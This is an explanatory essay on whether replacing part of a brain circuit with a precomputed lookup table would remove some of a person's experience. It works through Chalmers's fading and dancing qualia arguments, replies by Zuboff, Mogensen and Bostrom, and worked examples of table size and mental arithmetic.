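# Would replacing part of a brain circuit with a lookup table remove some of the experience it supports?

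## What is the question, and what would the replacement involve?

In this thought experiment from the philosophy of mind, a surgeon replaces a small group of connected neurons with a device, and the question is whether the person loses some of their experience. The device holds a list, prepared in advance, of the signals the neurons would have sent in response to every pattern of incoming signals they could have received. When signals come in, the device finds the matching entry and sends the signals listed there. It does not carry out the steps by which the neurons turned input into output. The rest of the brain receives exactly what it would have received without the operation, so the person says and does exactly what they would have otherwise.

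Experience here means what it is like for someone to be in a state, such as seeing red or working out a sum. Philosophers also call it phenomenal consciousness, and they call its particular qualities (the look of red, the ache of a headache) qualia. "Experience" is a narrower term than "mind", which also covers skill, speech and the ability to remember. By stipulation, those abilities survive the replacement as far as any observer could tell, so the question is only whether some experience would be lost.

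The case bears on substrate independence, the widely held view that a system's material does not matter to its consciousness if the pattern of causes and effects within it is right. Thought experiments supporting this view usually replace neurons with silicon parts that do the same job. A lookup table would change more than the material, because it would skip the circuit's internal work even if it were made of living cells. Someone could therefore accept the silicon replacements and still doubt that a lookup table would preserve the experience.

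### Where the scenario comes from

The scenario joins two older ideas, a mind that works by lookup and the replacement of neurons by artificial parts, a few at a time. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine, since nicknamed Blockhead, that holds a conversation by finding stored replies. Chalmers (1995) gives the best-known version of the replacement idea in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, and notes that Zenon Pylyshyn and others had discussed such cases from 1980 onwards. Both ideas came up again on the online forum LessWrong, in a discussion that ChrisHallquist opened with the question *How sure are you that brain emulations would be conscious?* A whole-brain emulation is a computer simulation of a particular brain, detailed enough to reproduce its behaviour. The opening post presented a choice between biological theorists, who hold that only living systems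 can be conscious, and functionalists, who hold that the right causal structure is enough in any material.

A commenter who wrote as private_messaging raised a difficulty that this choice leaves out. The commenter imagined being a big database with a stored reply to every question anyone could ask. "This database does not think, it just answers," they wrote, adding that they were pretty sure they were not such a database and would not want one to replace them. The same comment compares two programs. The first runs a brain emulation twice, has it type a number into a box each time, and returns the difference between the two numbers, which is always zero because the runs are identical. The second simply returns zero. Both programs compute the same mathematical function, but if emulations have experience at all, only the first contains somebody choosing a number. Computing the same function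 therefore does not guarantee the same experience.

The commenter thought they would not mind becoming a simulation that worked much as a brain does, but was wary of one that engineers had optimised into something equivalent and simpler. They also said that a practised skill can give the same results as a laboured one while feeling quite different.

The database in that comment replaces a whole person. Elsewhere in the thread, someone considered replacing only a small part of their brain. They said they had no idea what it would feel like from the inside, though they expected to look conscious from the outside. A sceptic can say that nobody is there if a database replaces the whole person, but if a table replaces only a few thousand neurons, somebody with beliefs and a voice presumably remains. The sceptic then has to say what that person is missing and why they do not mention it.

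### Parts, boundaries and grain

A subcircuit is a connected group of neurons, smaller than the whole brain, with identifiable incoming and outgoing signals. Its boundary separates it from everything outside it. The replacement must reproduce every signal that crosses the boundary, but it doesn't have to reproduce anything that happens inside.

Drawing that line takes care, because neurons release chemicals and alter the concentration of ions around them as well as sending electrical pulses along their fibres, and anything the neighbouring tissue responds to counts as a signal. When Chalmers imagined swapping a single neuron for a silicon chip, he dealt with this by giving the chip tiny transducers that take in electrical signals and chemical ions, convert them into digital form, and convert the chip's results back into the right electrical and chemical outputs. A lookup table would need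 the same kind of transducers at its edge. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence who took part in the LessWrong discussion, pointed out that thermal noise and quantum uncertainty make an exact, point-by-point match with a living brain unlikely. To replace a noisy circuit, the table would have to store the probability of each output and select among them at random according to those probabilities. The examples below assume a circuit without noise to keep the counting simple.

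The remaining definitions concern what happens inside the line. Functional organisation is the pattern of causal relations among a system's parts, its inputs and its outputs. Chalmers makes this exact. To specify a functional organisation one states

- how many components there are,
- which states each component can be in,
- how the next state of each component depends on the previous states of all the components and on the inputs, and how the outputs depend on those previous states.

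The list doesn't include what the components are made of. Two systems are functional isomorphs if they share an organisation and are in corresponding states at the time. Without the condition about states, Chalmers's sleeping twin might count as sharing his organisation, though the twin certainly wouldn't share his experiences.

Grain is how finely the description distinguishes the parts. A brain can be described very coarsely as two interacting hemispheres, or much more finely as about a hundred billion neurons. Chalmers's principle is that functional isomorphs have the same experiences if the grain is fine enough to determine how the system behaves and how it would behave in other circumstances. He thinks the level of neurons is probably fine enough and that a coarser level might be too.

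Whether a lookup table preserves the brain's functional organisation depends on how finely that organisation is described. Suppose the table replaces a subcircuit of fifty neurons. If the description treats the subcircuit as one component, with inputs, outputs and perhaps an internal state, then a suitable table is an equally good component and the organisation has not changed. If the description treats each neuron as a component, then a single store has replaced fifty components and all the dependencies among them. Both descriptions are accurate and detailed enough to determine what the person will do, so behaviour gives no reason to prefer either.

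The problem does not arise in Chalmers's thought experiment, because his chips replace neurons one for one. When two neighbouring neurons have been replaced, he removes the transducers between them and links the chips digitally, but there are still two chips. A commenter on LessWrong raised a corresponding problem for anyone who thinks inner structure matters, asking why they would stop at synapses, the junctions between neurons, rather than continue down to atoms. Someone who says that the table loses experience because it loses structure needs to explain which structure matters, and at what scale.

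### Three devices for the gap

A lookup table stores a precomputed output for every possible input and reads out the matching one. In its simplest form, it can only replace a circuit without memory. But real neurons' responses to a signal depend partly on what reached them a moment earlier, and a designer can account for this in two ways.

Each row of a *transition table* pairs an input and a current internal state with an output and a next state. The device stores a marker for its current state, which can be an arbitrary label. At each time step, it reads the row for its current input and state, sends the output and overwrites the marker. In the fifty-neuron circuit, other neurons act on each neuron to produce its next state, whereas the device replaces the whole fifty-part state at once with the next state listed in the row.

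Each row of a *history table* corresponds to a whole sequence of past inputs, counted from a known starting point. The table has no internal state to update, but it does need a log of every input so far. This log is a kind of memory, though it only copies the inputs and contains nothing the circuit would have computed from them.

A *recording* plays back one fixed sequence of outputs whatever the inputs are. Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2022) discuss a version that covers an entire brain: experimenters record the action potentials (electrical pulses) of every neuron during a conscious experience and later play them back into the same neurons. A recording that replaces a subcircuit matches the subcircuit's outputs only as long as the inputs are the same as on the original occasion. It lacks counterfactual sensitivity, a part's disposition to respond differently if its inputs had been different.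 Both kinds of table have that disposition at their boundary, for every input.

Another option is to remove part of the circuit and put nothing in its place. In *The partial brain thought experiment*, Mallah considers replacement parts that merely run through a predetermined sequence of states, but calls them a red herring because they draw attention away from what is left of the brain. He prefers to remove components altogether and suppose that the right signals, however improbably, keep arriving at the cut edges. On that occasion, the remaining tissue receives the same signals as it would from a recording or a lookup table.

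### Adding 23 and 45

Mallah illustrates his case with a person doing mental arithmetic, who thinks, "23 plus 45 equals 68. I didn't need to carry the one." The example needs no model of how brains add, and it is small enough to work through with each of the devices.

Suppose the subcircuit adds column by column, as children learn to do on paper. At each column it takes two digits and a carry, which is 0 or 1, and produces one digit of the answer and a new carry. A table for this step needs a row for each combination of inputs, so it has 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 rows. To add 23 and 45, the device uses the table twice, once for each column.

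1. Units: the inputs are 3 and 5, with carry 0. The row gives 8, with carry 0.
2. Tens: the inputs are 2 and 4, with the carry 0 from the units column. The row gives 6, with carry 0.

To add 27 and 45, a digit adder first adds 7 and 5 in the units column, which gives 2 and a carry of 1. It then adds 2, 4 and the carried 1 in the tens column, which gives 7, so the answer is 72. The digit adder is a transition table whose internal state is the carry, and the device physically passes that carry from one use to the next.

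Suppose a single table for sums of two-digit numbers replaces it. The table has 10,000 rows, one for each pair of numbers from 00 to 99 (100 × 100). The row for 23 and 45 contains 68, and the row for 27 and 45 contains 72. Whoever filled in the second row may have carried a one, but the device that reads the table only looks up the answer, so it has no step at which a carry could occur.

If the digits reach the device one column at a time, a history table can do the same job with 100 rows for the first column and 10,000 for the two columns together. It emits 2 after "7 and 5", and 7 after "7 and 5, then 2 and 4". Again, no row has an entry for a carry. A recording made while the person added 23 and 45 emits 8 and then 6, whatever digits the device receives. That output happens to be right for 33 and 35 but is wrong for 27 and 45.

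The table's required output depends on which signals cross the boundary between it and the rest of the brain. Mallah describes a person who knows that no carry was needed. If the rest of the brain can report on the carry, then a signal about the carry crosses the boundary, and the 10,000-row table must include it in the output, as in "72, carried a one". Because of that table entry, the person would sincerely say that they had carried a one.

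Like the big table, the digit adder relies on stored answers, since it looks up single columns and works out only how to combine them. *Any Realizable Implementation of a Sufficiently Large Lookup Table Must Be Conscious*, by julianrdcosta, compares hardware that stores answers with hardware that doesn't. The first is a 100-cell memory holding the products of all pairs of single digits, and the second is a small circuit that multiplies by shifting and adding. Both return 56 for 7 × 8, but the memory performs one read, while the circuit holds partial results and propagates carries over several steps. The memory takes about 3,000 transistors and the circuit about 1,500, so both fit easily in a pocket calculator.

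### How large the table would be

As the subcircuit grows, the table quickly becomes too large to fit easily. Suppose each line into the subcircuit is either on or off at each time step. Each extra line then doubles the number of possible inputs to the table, and so does each extra bit (a single two-way choice) of internal state.

| Replacement | Rows |
|---|---|
| Digit adder with carry | 200 |
| Single table for two-digit sums | 10,000 |
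| Transition table, 20 input lines, 10 bits of state | 2^30, about a billion |
| Table for one time step, 100 input lines, no state | 2^100, about 10^30 |
| Transition table, 100 input lines, 50 bits of state | 2^150, about 10^45 |
| History table, 100 input lines, ten time steps | 2^1000, about 10^301 |

The billion-row table would fit on a phone. With twenty output lines, each row takes about four bytes, so the whole table takes about four gigabytes. The table for 100 lines and a single time step would weigh around 60 tonnes even if each row took only one silicon atom, and the version with 50 bits of state would have nearly a thousandth of the mass of the Moon. The history table would need more rows than there are atoms in the observable universe, which has about 10^80. It is this large because each time step adds another 100 bits to the sequence the device must match, so ten steps make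 1,000 bits.

These circuits are small. Even 100 lines is fewer than the thousands of connections a single neuron in the cortex commonly receives. There is the same kind of gap between computing answers and storing them outside the brain. julianrdcosta estimates that Pythia 12b, a fairly small language model, takes up about 40 gigabytes, while a table of its outputs for every possible input would take up 1.8 × 10^9641 bytes.

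Learning makes the table even larger, because it changes the strengths of the circuit's connections and therefore how the circuit responds to the same input. A transition table has to include those strengths in the internal state. If the circuit has 1,000 synapses and each can take sixteen distinguishable strengths, that adds four bits per synapse and multiplies the number of rows by 2^4000. A history table has to cover every input since the day of the operation, because any of them may still affect the response. With time steps of a millisecond, one day's history on 100 lines takes more than eight billion bits. A table without these additions would match the circuit at first, but its responses would later diverge from the circuit's, and the difference would eventually show in the person's behaviour.

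### What an unbuildable device can test

Nobody will build most of these tables. They can still test a principle, because a principle covers cases that never arise. Someone who holds that the same signals at the boundary always mean the same experience has made a claim about every device that sends those signals, with no exemption for heavy ones. If they then balk at the table, they must give up the principle or restrict it, and a restriction needs a reason. Size alone looks like a poor one. The phone-sized table raises the same question as the one that outweighs a mountain, even if it is doubtful that so small a circuit contributes any experience of its own. (Whether a table too large to build can count as scientific evidence is a harder matter, on which julianrdcosta and the neuroscientist Erik Hoel disagree.)

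Chalmers uses his own replacement story only to show what each view of consciousness commits its supporters to. He compares it to Schrödinger's cat, which does the same for interpretations of quantum mechanics without establishing which is correct. He also separates logical possibility from empirical possibility. We can describe, without contradiction, a person whose experience has dimmed without their noticing, but this does not show that the laws of nature would allow it. Likewise, even if it is easy to imagine that the table changes nothing, it might still change something.

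The thought experiment is much less informative about real devices. It stipulates that the replacement sends the right signals, so it cannot show that any physical device would. In *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen notes that even Chalmers's principle is consistent with a world in which only systems of neurons, glia (the brain's supporting cells) and the like can be conscious, because natural law may prevent other materials from having the required organisation. The principle describes what would follow if a silicon part had that organisation, without implying that engineers can make one.

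A real implant for a sizeable circuit would not be a full lookup table either. The table would need too much storage, so the implant would have to compute most of its outputs, and an argument that the table removes experience would not automatically apply to the implant. A chip with one working part for each neuron keeps nearly all of the structure that the table discards. Designs that merge some steps, store some results and compute the rest are harder to judge, much like the optimised emulations that worried private_messaging. Judging them would require knowing which feature of the table is supposed to remove experience.

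## Does the gradual-replacement argument show that nothing would be lost?

In the best-known argument that the person would lose nothing, silicon chips replace neurons one at a time. Chalmers uses it to defend his principle of organisational invariance, which states that systems with the same functional organisation have the same experiences.

Tom Cuda had used a similar series of replacements ten years earlier. In *Against Neural Chauvinism*, Cuda (1985) imagined a large pool of homunculi, or tiny people, who know neurophysiology well and carry devices that can read and change a neuron's state. They take over the work of someone's neurons step by step. Cuda was answering the philosopher John Searle and other physicalists who reject functionalism because it attributes conscious states to things like a brain simulator made of water pipes. He said explicitly that he was not arguing that functionalism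 is true.

### Fading qualia

Chalmers's argument runs as follows.

1. Suppose that a system could have the same functional organisation as a conscious person and yet have no experience at all. Call the system Robot, and suppose that it has a silicon chip wherever the person has a neuron.
2. Construct a series of cases from the person to Robot by exchanging one neuron at a time for a chip that does the same local job. Everyone in the series has the same functional organisation, so everyone behaves in the same way.
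3. The person has vivid experience and Robot has none. Somewhere in between, experience either vanishes at a single step or fades over many steps.
4. If it vanishes at a single step, exchanging one neuron for a chip can abolish a whole field of experience, which is very implausible.
5. If it fades, someone in the middle of the series has dim experience while sincerely judging it to be vivid, which is also implausible.
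6. So the supposition in step 1 is probably false, and Robot's experience is as rich as the person's.

In *Fading qualia and dancing qualia*, Speaks (2018) condenses this argument into two premises: if absent qualia are possible, then so are fading qualia, and fading qualia are not possible. "Possible" here means possible under the actual laws of nature.

Chalmers objects that a sudden disappearance of experience would require a discontinuity in the laws of nature unlike any we know, and that the point at which it happened would be arbitrary. We could even run the series of replacements inside a single neuron, so that exchanging a few molecules switched experience off. Aides, in *Yet Another Objection to Fading and Dancing Qualia*, replies that gradual causes often have sudden effects. If someone cuts through a rope fibre by fibre, a vase hanging from it will at some point fall and smash.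 Chalmers answers such examples by saying that the quantities involved still pass through intermediate values, however quickly, as the vase passes through every height on its way down. Experience that behaved like that would fade, and the argument would move to step 5.

In step 5 the intermediate person is called Joe. Chalmers imagines himself at a basketball game, with bright red and yellow uniforms, a roaring crowd and a throbbing headache. Joe is at the same game, but he sees tepid pink and murky brown, hears a distant rumble and feels only a twinge. He nevertheless exclaims at the bright uniforms and complains about the noise. If judgements consist in how a system functions, he also judges that his experiences are vivid. Experience does fade in ordinary life, for instance as people fall asleep, but their functioning changes along with it. Joe's functioning has not changed at all, and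 Chalmers finds it hard to believe that a rational, conscious being with nothing wrong with him could be so mistaken about what he is experiencing. (People who deny their own blindness are an apparent counterexample, but Chalmers replies that their reasoning is impaired.)

Searle had described a different intermediate case, in which a person knows he is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly reporting a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in the system could hold this horrified belief. The remaining neurons are behaving exactly as they would on an ordinary, pleasant afternoon at the game, and Searle doesn't suppose that the chips hold the new belief.

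### Dancing qualia

If the argument succeeds, Robot has experiences, but they might still differ from the person's. For example, Robot might see blue where the person sees red. Chalmers's dancing qualia argument addresses this possibility. He divides the series into tenths. Red and blue differ so much that the experiences in at least one pair of neighbouring cases must differ noticeably, although the two systems differ in no more than a tenth of the brain. He then imagines installing the second system's silicon circuit in the first system's head as a backup, with a switch that transfers control between the neurons and the chips. Each time someone flips the switch, the apple the person is looking at changes from looking red to looking blue, or back again. The person notices nothing, because the two circuits send the same signals to the rest of the brain. Chalmers thought this even harder to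 accept than Joe's situation, though Mogensen reports that Chalmers now considers the fading argument stronger.

In *Let's Dance!*, van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima accuse Chalmers of equivocating in the switch argument. Aides points out that if brains are partly random, two equivalent circuits will drift into different states, and alternating between them could produce a sequence of signals that neither would produce alone. The person might notice this, but that would show only that the switching had introduced a fault, not that the two circuits support different experiences.

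### Whether a table meets the conditions

Chalmers says that replacing a neuron with a chip makes no difference to the functional organisation as long as the chip has the right input-output function. The chip could therefore look up its outputs in a table. A simplified neuron with twenty on-off inputs and no memory would need a table of 2^20 rows, or about a million. If a surgeon replaced every neuron in the brain with its own table, the brain would have as many components as before, each depending on the others as before, so the argument would apply in full. Someone who accepts the argument for chips therefore can't object to lookup as such.

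Replacing many neurons with a single table is a different case. For example, a circuit might have three neurons and two incoming lines, if we ignore the time that signals take to travel. Neuron A fires if at least one line is on, neuron B fires if both are on, and neuron C, which sends the circuit's only output, fires if A fires and B does not.

| Incoming lines | A | B | C (output) |
|---|---|---|---|
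| both off | silent | silent | silent |
| one on | fires | silent | fires |
| both on | fires | fires | silent |

With a separate table for each neuron, signals still pass from A and B to C. If the surgeon silenced B, C would start to fire when both lines were on. A single table for the whole circuit contains only the first and last columns. It sends the same output to the rest of the brain, but no part of it corresponds to A or B, so there is no B to silence. One table for a thousand neurons would likewise remove every relation among them.

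The principle of organisational invariance covers such a table if the description may treat the thousand neurons as one component. Read literally, Chalmers's definition allows this, because it requires only enough detail to determine behaviour. The person's experience would then be unchanged. Mogensen acknowledges in a footnote that replacements coarser than a neuron might preserve the organisation in Chalmers's sense. But treating the whole brain as one component also gives enough detail to determine behaviour, so on this reading the principle would also cover a single table for the whole brain. Anyone who doubts that a whole-brain table would be conscious has to require more detail than that. Chalmers uses the level of neurons throughout, and at that level one table for a thousand neurons does not generally preserve the organisation.

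Chalmers's own version of the homunculi suggests an exception. He imagines them taking over one another's jobs, keeping notes on each component's state, until a single homunculus runs the whole system. He thinks the system would still have experiences if its causal organisation survived, even if only among marks on paper. A transition table could meet the same condition. Suppose its internal state is a string of a thousand digits, one for each neuron. Each digit's next value then depends on the inputs and the earlier digits just as the neuron's next state did. If the table uses an arbitrary label instead, no part of the label corresponds to any particular neuron, and a history table stores no such states. By Chalmers's definition, then, two tables that behave identically could differ in whether they preserve the organisation, simply because only one has a separate digit for each neuron. That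 seems a slight difference for experience to depend on. A sceptic could deny that even this table preserves the organisation, since looking up a single row sets all thousand digits, whereas the neurons acted on each other.

For tables without such records, part of the argument still works. A thousand single-neuron tables could be merged one at a time, with the signals at the boundary kept the same throughout. If the final table supports less experience than the neurons did, some experience must have disappeared either at a single merger or gradually over many. The rest of the brain does the same things at every stage, so the person's reports stay the same, as do any judgements formed outside the boundary. Chalmers's reply to Searle also applies, because nothing changes in the untouched neurons that could amount to a new belief about going blind.

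However, the merged table undermines Chalmers's reason for calling the intermediate person, Joe, fully rational. Chalmers says that Joe's processes work as well as his own because he and Joe are functional isomorphs. As Mogensen notes, Ned Block objects to this even when the replacements are chips: if Joe's experience has faded, his introspective processes are misfiring, and it begs the question to define a malfunction purely in terms of organisation. With a merged table, Chalmers's defenders can't appeal to a neuron-level isomorphism. If the table is in the early visual cortex, they can still point out that the circuits for reasoning and introspection are intact. If it replaces part of the circuitry that forms judgements about experience, the two sides will disagree about whether the person still makes those judgements.

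The switch argument adapts more easily to the table, since the switch operates only at the boundary. The surgeon would have to keep feeding the table its inputs while it was disconnected, so that its state or log stayed current, as Chalmers allows in his own version. The person would notice nothing as control passed between neurons and table. But Chalmers also gives a supporting argument that doesn't apply to the table. He says that if experience depended on details below the level of function, our qualia might be dancing all the time, because the molecules in our neurons are always changing. Someone who objects only to the table can answer that these changes preserve the relations between neurons.

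The size of the replacement also matters. Chalmers concedes that flipping a switch might change an experience too slightly for anyone to notice, as when dark red becomes very slightly darker. A thousand neurons make up about a hundred-millionth of the brain, so a loss due to the table might be that slight. But a surgeon could install many such tables and control them with one switch. If each table made a small difference, the combined change ought to be noticeable.

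### Replacing a whole region at once

Another version of the argument applies directly to lookup tables. In *What Is a Mind?*, Zuboff replaces a whole chunk of the brain with a gadget and stipulates only that the gadget has the same causal relations with the rest of the brain as the chunk did. In one of his examples, a surgeon secretly replaces the left half of the visual cortex, which processes the right side of the visual field. The next day the person thinks, talks and acts as if both sides look normal. If the right side looked metallic or had gone missing, it would clash with the left side and with the person's visual memories, yet the clash could not show up in the person's speech, memory or imagination. Zuboff calls this absurd and concludes that the visual cortex contributes to experience only through its effects on the rest of the brain.

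Zuboff goes further and imagines a hollow shell that emits random impulses, which by luck match those the visual cortex would have sent. He thinks the visual experience would be the same even then. But he doesn't extend this to every part of the brain. He thinks a shell in place of the whole brain would move the body mindlessly. A shell in place of one hemisphere would abolish that hemisphere's functions and their experience, while the other hemisphere went on responding to both sides of the visual field, believing that nothing was wrong. In areas that carry out functions such as speech and voluntary movement, a replacement has to respect the boundaries between functions. Zuboff thinks that replacing single neurons carries no risk of fusing or losing functions, but a table that replaces thousands of neurons might do either.

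On Zuboff's account, then, the effect of a lookup table depends on where it is placed, and a table in the visual cortex would remove no experience. The weak point is his inference from the same effects to the same experience. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, suggests that if the back of the brain changed but sent the same signals forward, an introspective system near the front could miss a real change in experience. Zuboff's answer depends on his theory that for an object to look a certain way to someone is for them to be ready to respond to it in the corresponding ways. Readers who don't share that theory may find an undetected change strange but not absurd, especially since Zuboff's own hemisphere case involves a loss that the remaining hemisphere doesn't detect.

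### Mogensen's reply

Mogensen accepts what Chalmers says about behaviour and shows how someone could still deny that Robot is conscious. He uses a biological theory on which consciousness is essentially a kind of activity in neural tissue, much as water is essentially liquid H2O and not just any clear, drinkable liquid. On this theory, the experience of watching the basketball game is a particular brain-wide pattern of activity that binds many separate groups of neurons. He also assumes that consciousness has vague boundaries and that conscious brain activity is holistic.

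The vagueness arises because nobody can say exactly how much neural tissue a system must contain for its activity to count as brain activity. Mogensen compares the series to a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers replace the bronze with gold, a tiny piece at a time. At some stage it becomes indeterminate whether the statue is a bronze of Aristotle, but it is never a bronze of anyone else. Mogensen says the overall pattern of activity likewise stays the same along the series from the person to Robot, and the only thing that becomes unclear is whether it is still a pattern of *brain* activity. So it becomes indeterminate whether Joe has the original, vivid experience, but he never has a dimmer one.

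Made-up numbers help show how this blocks the dilemma. Suppose we could reasonably draw the line for brain activity anywhere between 40 and 60 per cent neural tissue. According to supervaluationism, a theory of vagueness, a sentence is true if it is true wherever we draw the line, false if it is false wherever we draw it, and otherwise neither. The claim that the person has the vivid experience is then true at 70 per cent neural tissue, false at 30 per cent, and neither at 50 per cent. If we allow degrees of truth, the claim is about half true at 50 per cent, and its degree of truth falls gradually as neurons are replaced. We cannot truly say of any particular neuron that the vivid experience was present before its replacement and absent afterwards, so this account avoids the sudden disappearance. Nor does anyone determinately have a faded experience and mistake it for a vivid one, so Joe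 is not the deluded subject of step 5.

Joe may still assert that he is definitely conscious. Mogensen doesn't think this matters, because Robot says the same and everyone who rejects Chalmers's principle has already accepted that Robot is wrong. Chalmers's premise is that *conscious* beings can generally judge their experiences accurately. He bases it on observation, but we have no uncontroversial examples of half-conscious beings whose judgements we could check.

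Supervaluationists do have to accept that *some* neuron makes the difference, even though this is not true of any particular one. Epistemicists, who hold that vague words have sharp boundaries we can't discover, have to accept that one particular neuron does. Mogensen argues that neither group should be embarrassed by this. If you write "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" over and over, pressing more lightly each time until the pencil leaves no mark, the writing gets fainter, but the socks it describes stay bright yellow for as long as there is a sentence to read. Similarly, the physical vehicle of an experience may degrade while what it represents stays vivid to the end. Joe would then have no dull colours to overlook. Any other difference would be hard for him to detect, because people who try to attend to their experience of a blue sky usually find themselves attending to the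 blue of the sky.

Nick Bostrom makes a similar-sounding suggestion, that Joe's experience has the same quality as the original but there is less of it, in the way that there is more pain when more people are in pain. Mogensen objects that this doesn't answer Chalmers, because if the quality survives every reduction in quantity, Robot is conscious, and if it survives only until the final step, experience suddenly disappears.

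In a harder version of the series, the surgeon starts by replacing all and only the neurons that encode visual information. One would expect Joe to lose his visual experience but keep his hearing and his headache. He would still say that he saw the game, so he would be conscious and badly mistaken, as Chalmers's argument requires. Mogensen avoids this by adopting neural holism, the view that the parts of a brain-wide pattern support experiences only by belonging to such a pattern. The neurons that encode the crowd's noise, for example, don't produce an experience of noise by themselves. Joe therefore has the entire experience, colours included, if the whole pattern still counts as brain activity, and none of it if it doesn't. If it is indeterminate whether the pattern counts, it is indeterminate whether he has any part of the experience. Mogensen says that damage to the visual cortex is different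 because the pattern across the brain then no longer contains the visual information, whereas Joe's pattern still does, with silicon parts contributing.

If the boundary of consciousness is vague, Joe's consciousness can end without an abrupt cutoff, and holism rules out a stage at which he determinately has only part of the original experience. A biological theorist who accepts both vagueness and holism can therefore reject Chalmers's conclusion without supposing that conscious people are very poor judges of their own experience.

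### What a defender of Chalmers can answer

One response is to deny that consciousness can be vague. Chalmers has the intuition that it can't be, and Simon (2016) argues for this in *Vagueness and Zombies*. Simon thinks experience is like a light, which can be bright or dim but is on if it gives off any light at all. He argues that for any borderline case, some description would show a competent speaker why it is borderline. For example, being told that a man is 5'10" can show us why he is a borderline case of "tall". But we can conceive of zombies, beings physically like us with no experience, so a physical description of the half-silicon Joe could also fit a being who plainly had none. The description therefore can't show us that Joe is a borderline case.

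Mogensen thinks that arguments for a sharp boundary between conscious and unconscious face serious difficulties. Life evolved by small steps, and he finds it incredible that a sharp line separates the last unconscious creature from the first conscious one. He also says that assuming a sharp boundary comes close to begging the question against biological theorists, because what counts as brain activity is obviously vague. Simon's argument would not undermine the pencil analogy, since an epistemicist might not need "conscious" to be a vague word at all.

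Chalmers himself accepts a form of the other assumption, holism, with some caveats, even though it looks easier to reject. Holism explains why a person's experiences at a given moment belong together in one overall experience. It also fits the theory that consciousness depends on information becoming available across the whole brain. Holism would be undermined by a major rival, Victor Lamme's theory, on which activity looping within the visual areas is enough for visual experience. But such activity need not be available for report, so Lamme's theory also makes it easier to believe that people can be wrong about their experience. A defender of Chalmers who relied on it would be giving up the premise that Joe could not be so mistaken. Mogensen mentions a possible way out in the work of the philosopher Geoffrey Lee, who argues against holism without relying on local theories and claims that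 even brain-wide theories allow experiences to be built up from independent parts. Mogensen believes that his own, weaker form of holism escapes Lee's objections, but he doesn't argue the point in depth.

A defender can also ask what evidence biological theorists have that neural tissue matters. A commenter on Mogensen's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that introspection responds only to causal details that a brain shares with a simulation of it, so the brain has no better introspective reason than the simulation to believe it is conscious. This challenges the biological theory but doesn't show that it is false. The commenter leans towards a more radical conclusion, that phenomenal consciousness as philosophers usually describe it is an illusion.

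### Holism and a small table

Mogensen's reply gives little support to the idea that a small table would remove *some* of a person's experience. After the surgeon replaces a thousand neurons, 99.999999 per cent of the brain is still neural tissue, so the whole is determinately a brain. If the brain-wide pattern is unchanged, holism implies that the person has the complete experience. A holist can therefore believe that Robot feels nothing and still agree with Chalmers that a person with one small table loses nothing.

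But chips preserve the overall pattern down to single neurons, and Mogensen relies on this when he says that Joe never has a different experience from the original. A merged table removes the activity of a thousand neurons from the pattern. If the experience depends on a pattern so specific that those thousand neurons matter, the person may now have a slightly different experience and judge it to be the same. That would be a mild case of the error Mogensen set out to avoid. If the experience depends only on broader features of the pattern, such as which groups of neurons share information, the table leaves the experience unchanged.

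Someone who thinks the table removes only a piece of visual experience will probably prefer a local theory. On Lamme's view, for instance, the table might end the looping activity that made one patch of the scene visible to the person. The person would still describe that patch correctly, so a supporter of this view also has to explain how people can be wrong about whether they are having a visual experience.

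## Could part of an experience go missing without the person noticing?

If the lookup table removes some of a person's experience, the person will still describe that experience as though it were all there. Whether the description is wrong depends on the kind of loss. There are at least four possibilities. In each row below, someone looks at a red apple and sincerely says, "It looks bright red to me."

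| What "some of it is gone" could mean | The person's experience of the apple | Is the statement true? |
|---|---|---|
| A content is missing | They experience the apple's shape but not its colour | No |
| The experience is dimmer | The apple looks pale pink | No |
| There is less of the experience | The apple looks exactly as red as before, but the quantity of experience is smaller | Yes |
| There is no fact about how much remains | It is indeterminate whether the apple looks any way to them | Neither true nor false |

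The person is mistaken about their own experience only if the replacement removes some of its content or makes it dimmer. The fading qualia argument depends on such mistakes being implausible, so a sceptic can avoid it by claiming instead that the replacement reduces the quantity of experience or makes the experience indeterminate.

Dimming is hard to define. Chalmers imagines that Joe, the person halfway along the series of replacements, sees tepid pink where he used to see bright red. Schwitzgebel (2024), in *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*, remarks that an experience of pink seems to differ from an experience of red in its content, without being any less of an experience. He doesn't pursue the point, because he thinks borderline consciousness may be impossible to imagine. But if he is right about pink, a table that turned red into pink would change the person's experience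 without removing any of it. Chalmers also supposes that Joe has lost many of the distinctions between shades of red, which is a clearer case of removal, although what Joe has lost is content.

### Less of the same experience

In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) argues that the amount of an experience can vary while its quality stays the same. He first argues that two brains in identical states have two experiences rather than sharing one. If they shared one, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain to the world. And if the universe is infinite, every possible brain state probably exists somewhere already, so hurting someone would not add any pain either.

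Bostrom then assumes that a computer running a suitable program would have experiences, and considers what would happen if its parts were unreliable. An AND gate should output 1 if both its inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. In his example, an unreliable gate does this correctly with a probability of 99 per cent. A calculation with 1,000 such steps would finish without an error about once in 23,000 attempts, and in that run every gate would do what a reliable gate would have done.

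Bostrom then considers a series of less and less reliable computers that all happen to produce the right outputs, ending with one whose parts produce outputs at random. The reliable computer has the experience, but Bostrom thinks the random one has none, because it matched the program only by chance. He finds a sharp cutoff between them implausible. The experience also can't disappear piece by piece, because the unreliability affects every part of the program equally. He concludes that the whole experience is present in a smaller quantity, so a system might have 0.85 of a stream of experience, for example. If a pain fell from 1 unit to 0.3, it would feel exactly the same, but there would be less of it. Bostrom also considers the view that it is indeterminate whether the unreliable computer runs the program, and suggests that fractions could then make our concept of a mind more precise.

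On this account, the amount of Joe's experience could shrink without his overlooking anything, because its quality would stay the same. But the account doesn't apply easily to the lookup table. Bostrom's fractions arise because the parts might have responded differently to the same inputs, whereas the table's response to each input is fixed. Even if the table carries out the circuit's computation to a lesser degree because it skips the steps, that would give no reason for the person's whole experience to shrink evenly, since the table replaces only one circuit.

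The indeterminacy view has a similar problem. Mogensen's version depends on how much neural tissue remains, and one small lookup table leaves nearly all of it in place. A supporter would need another source of vagueness, perhaps in what counts as carrying out the same computation.

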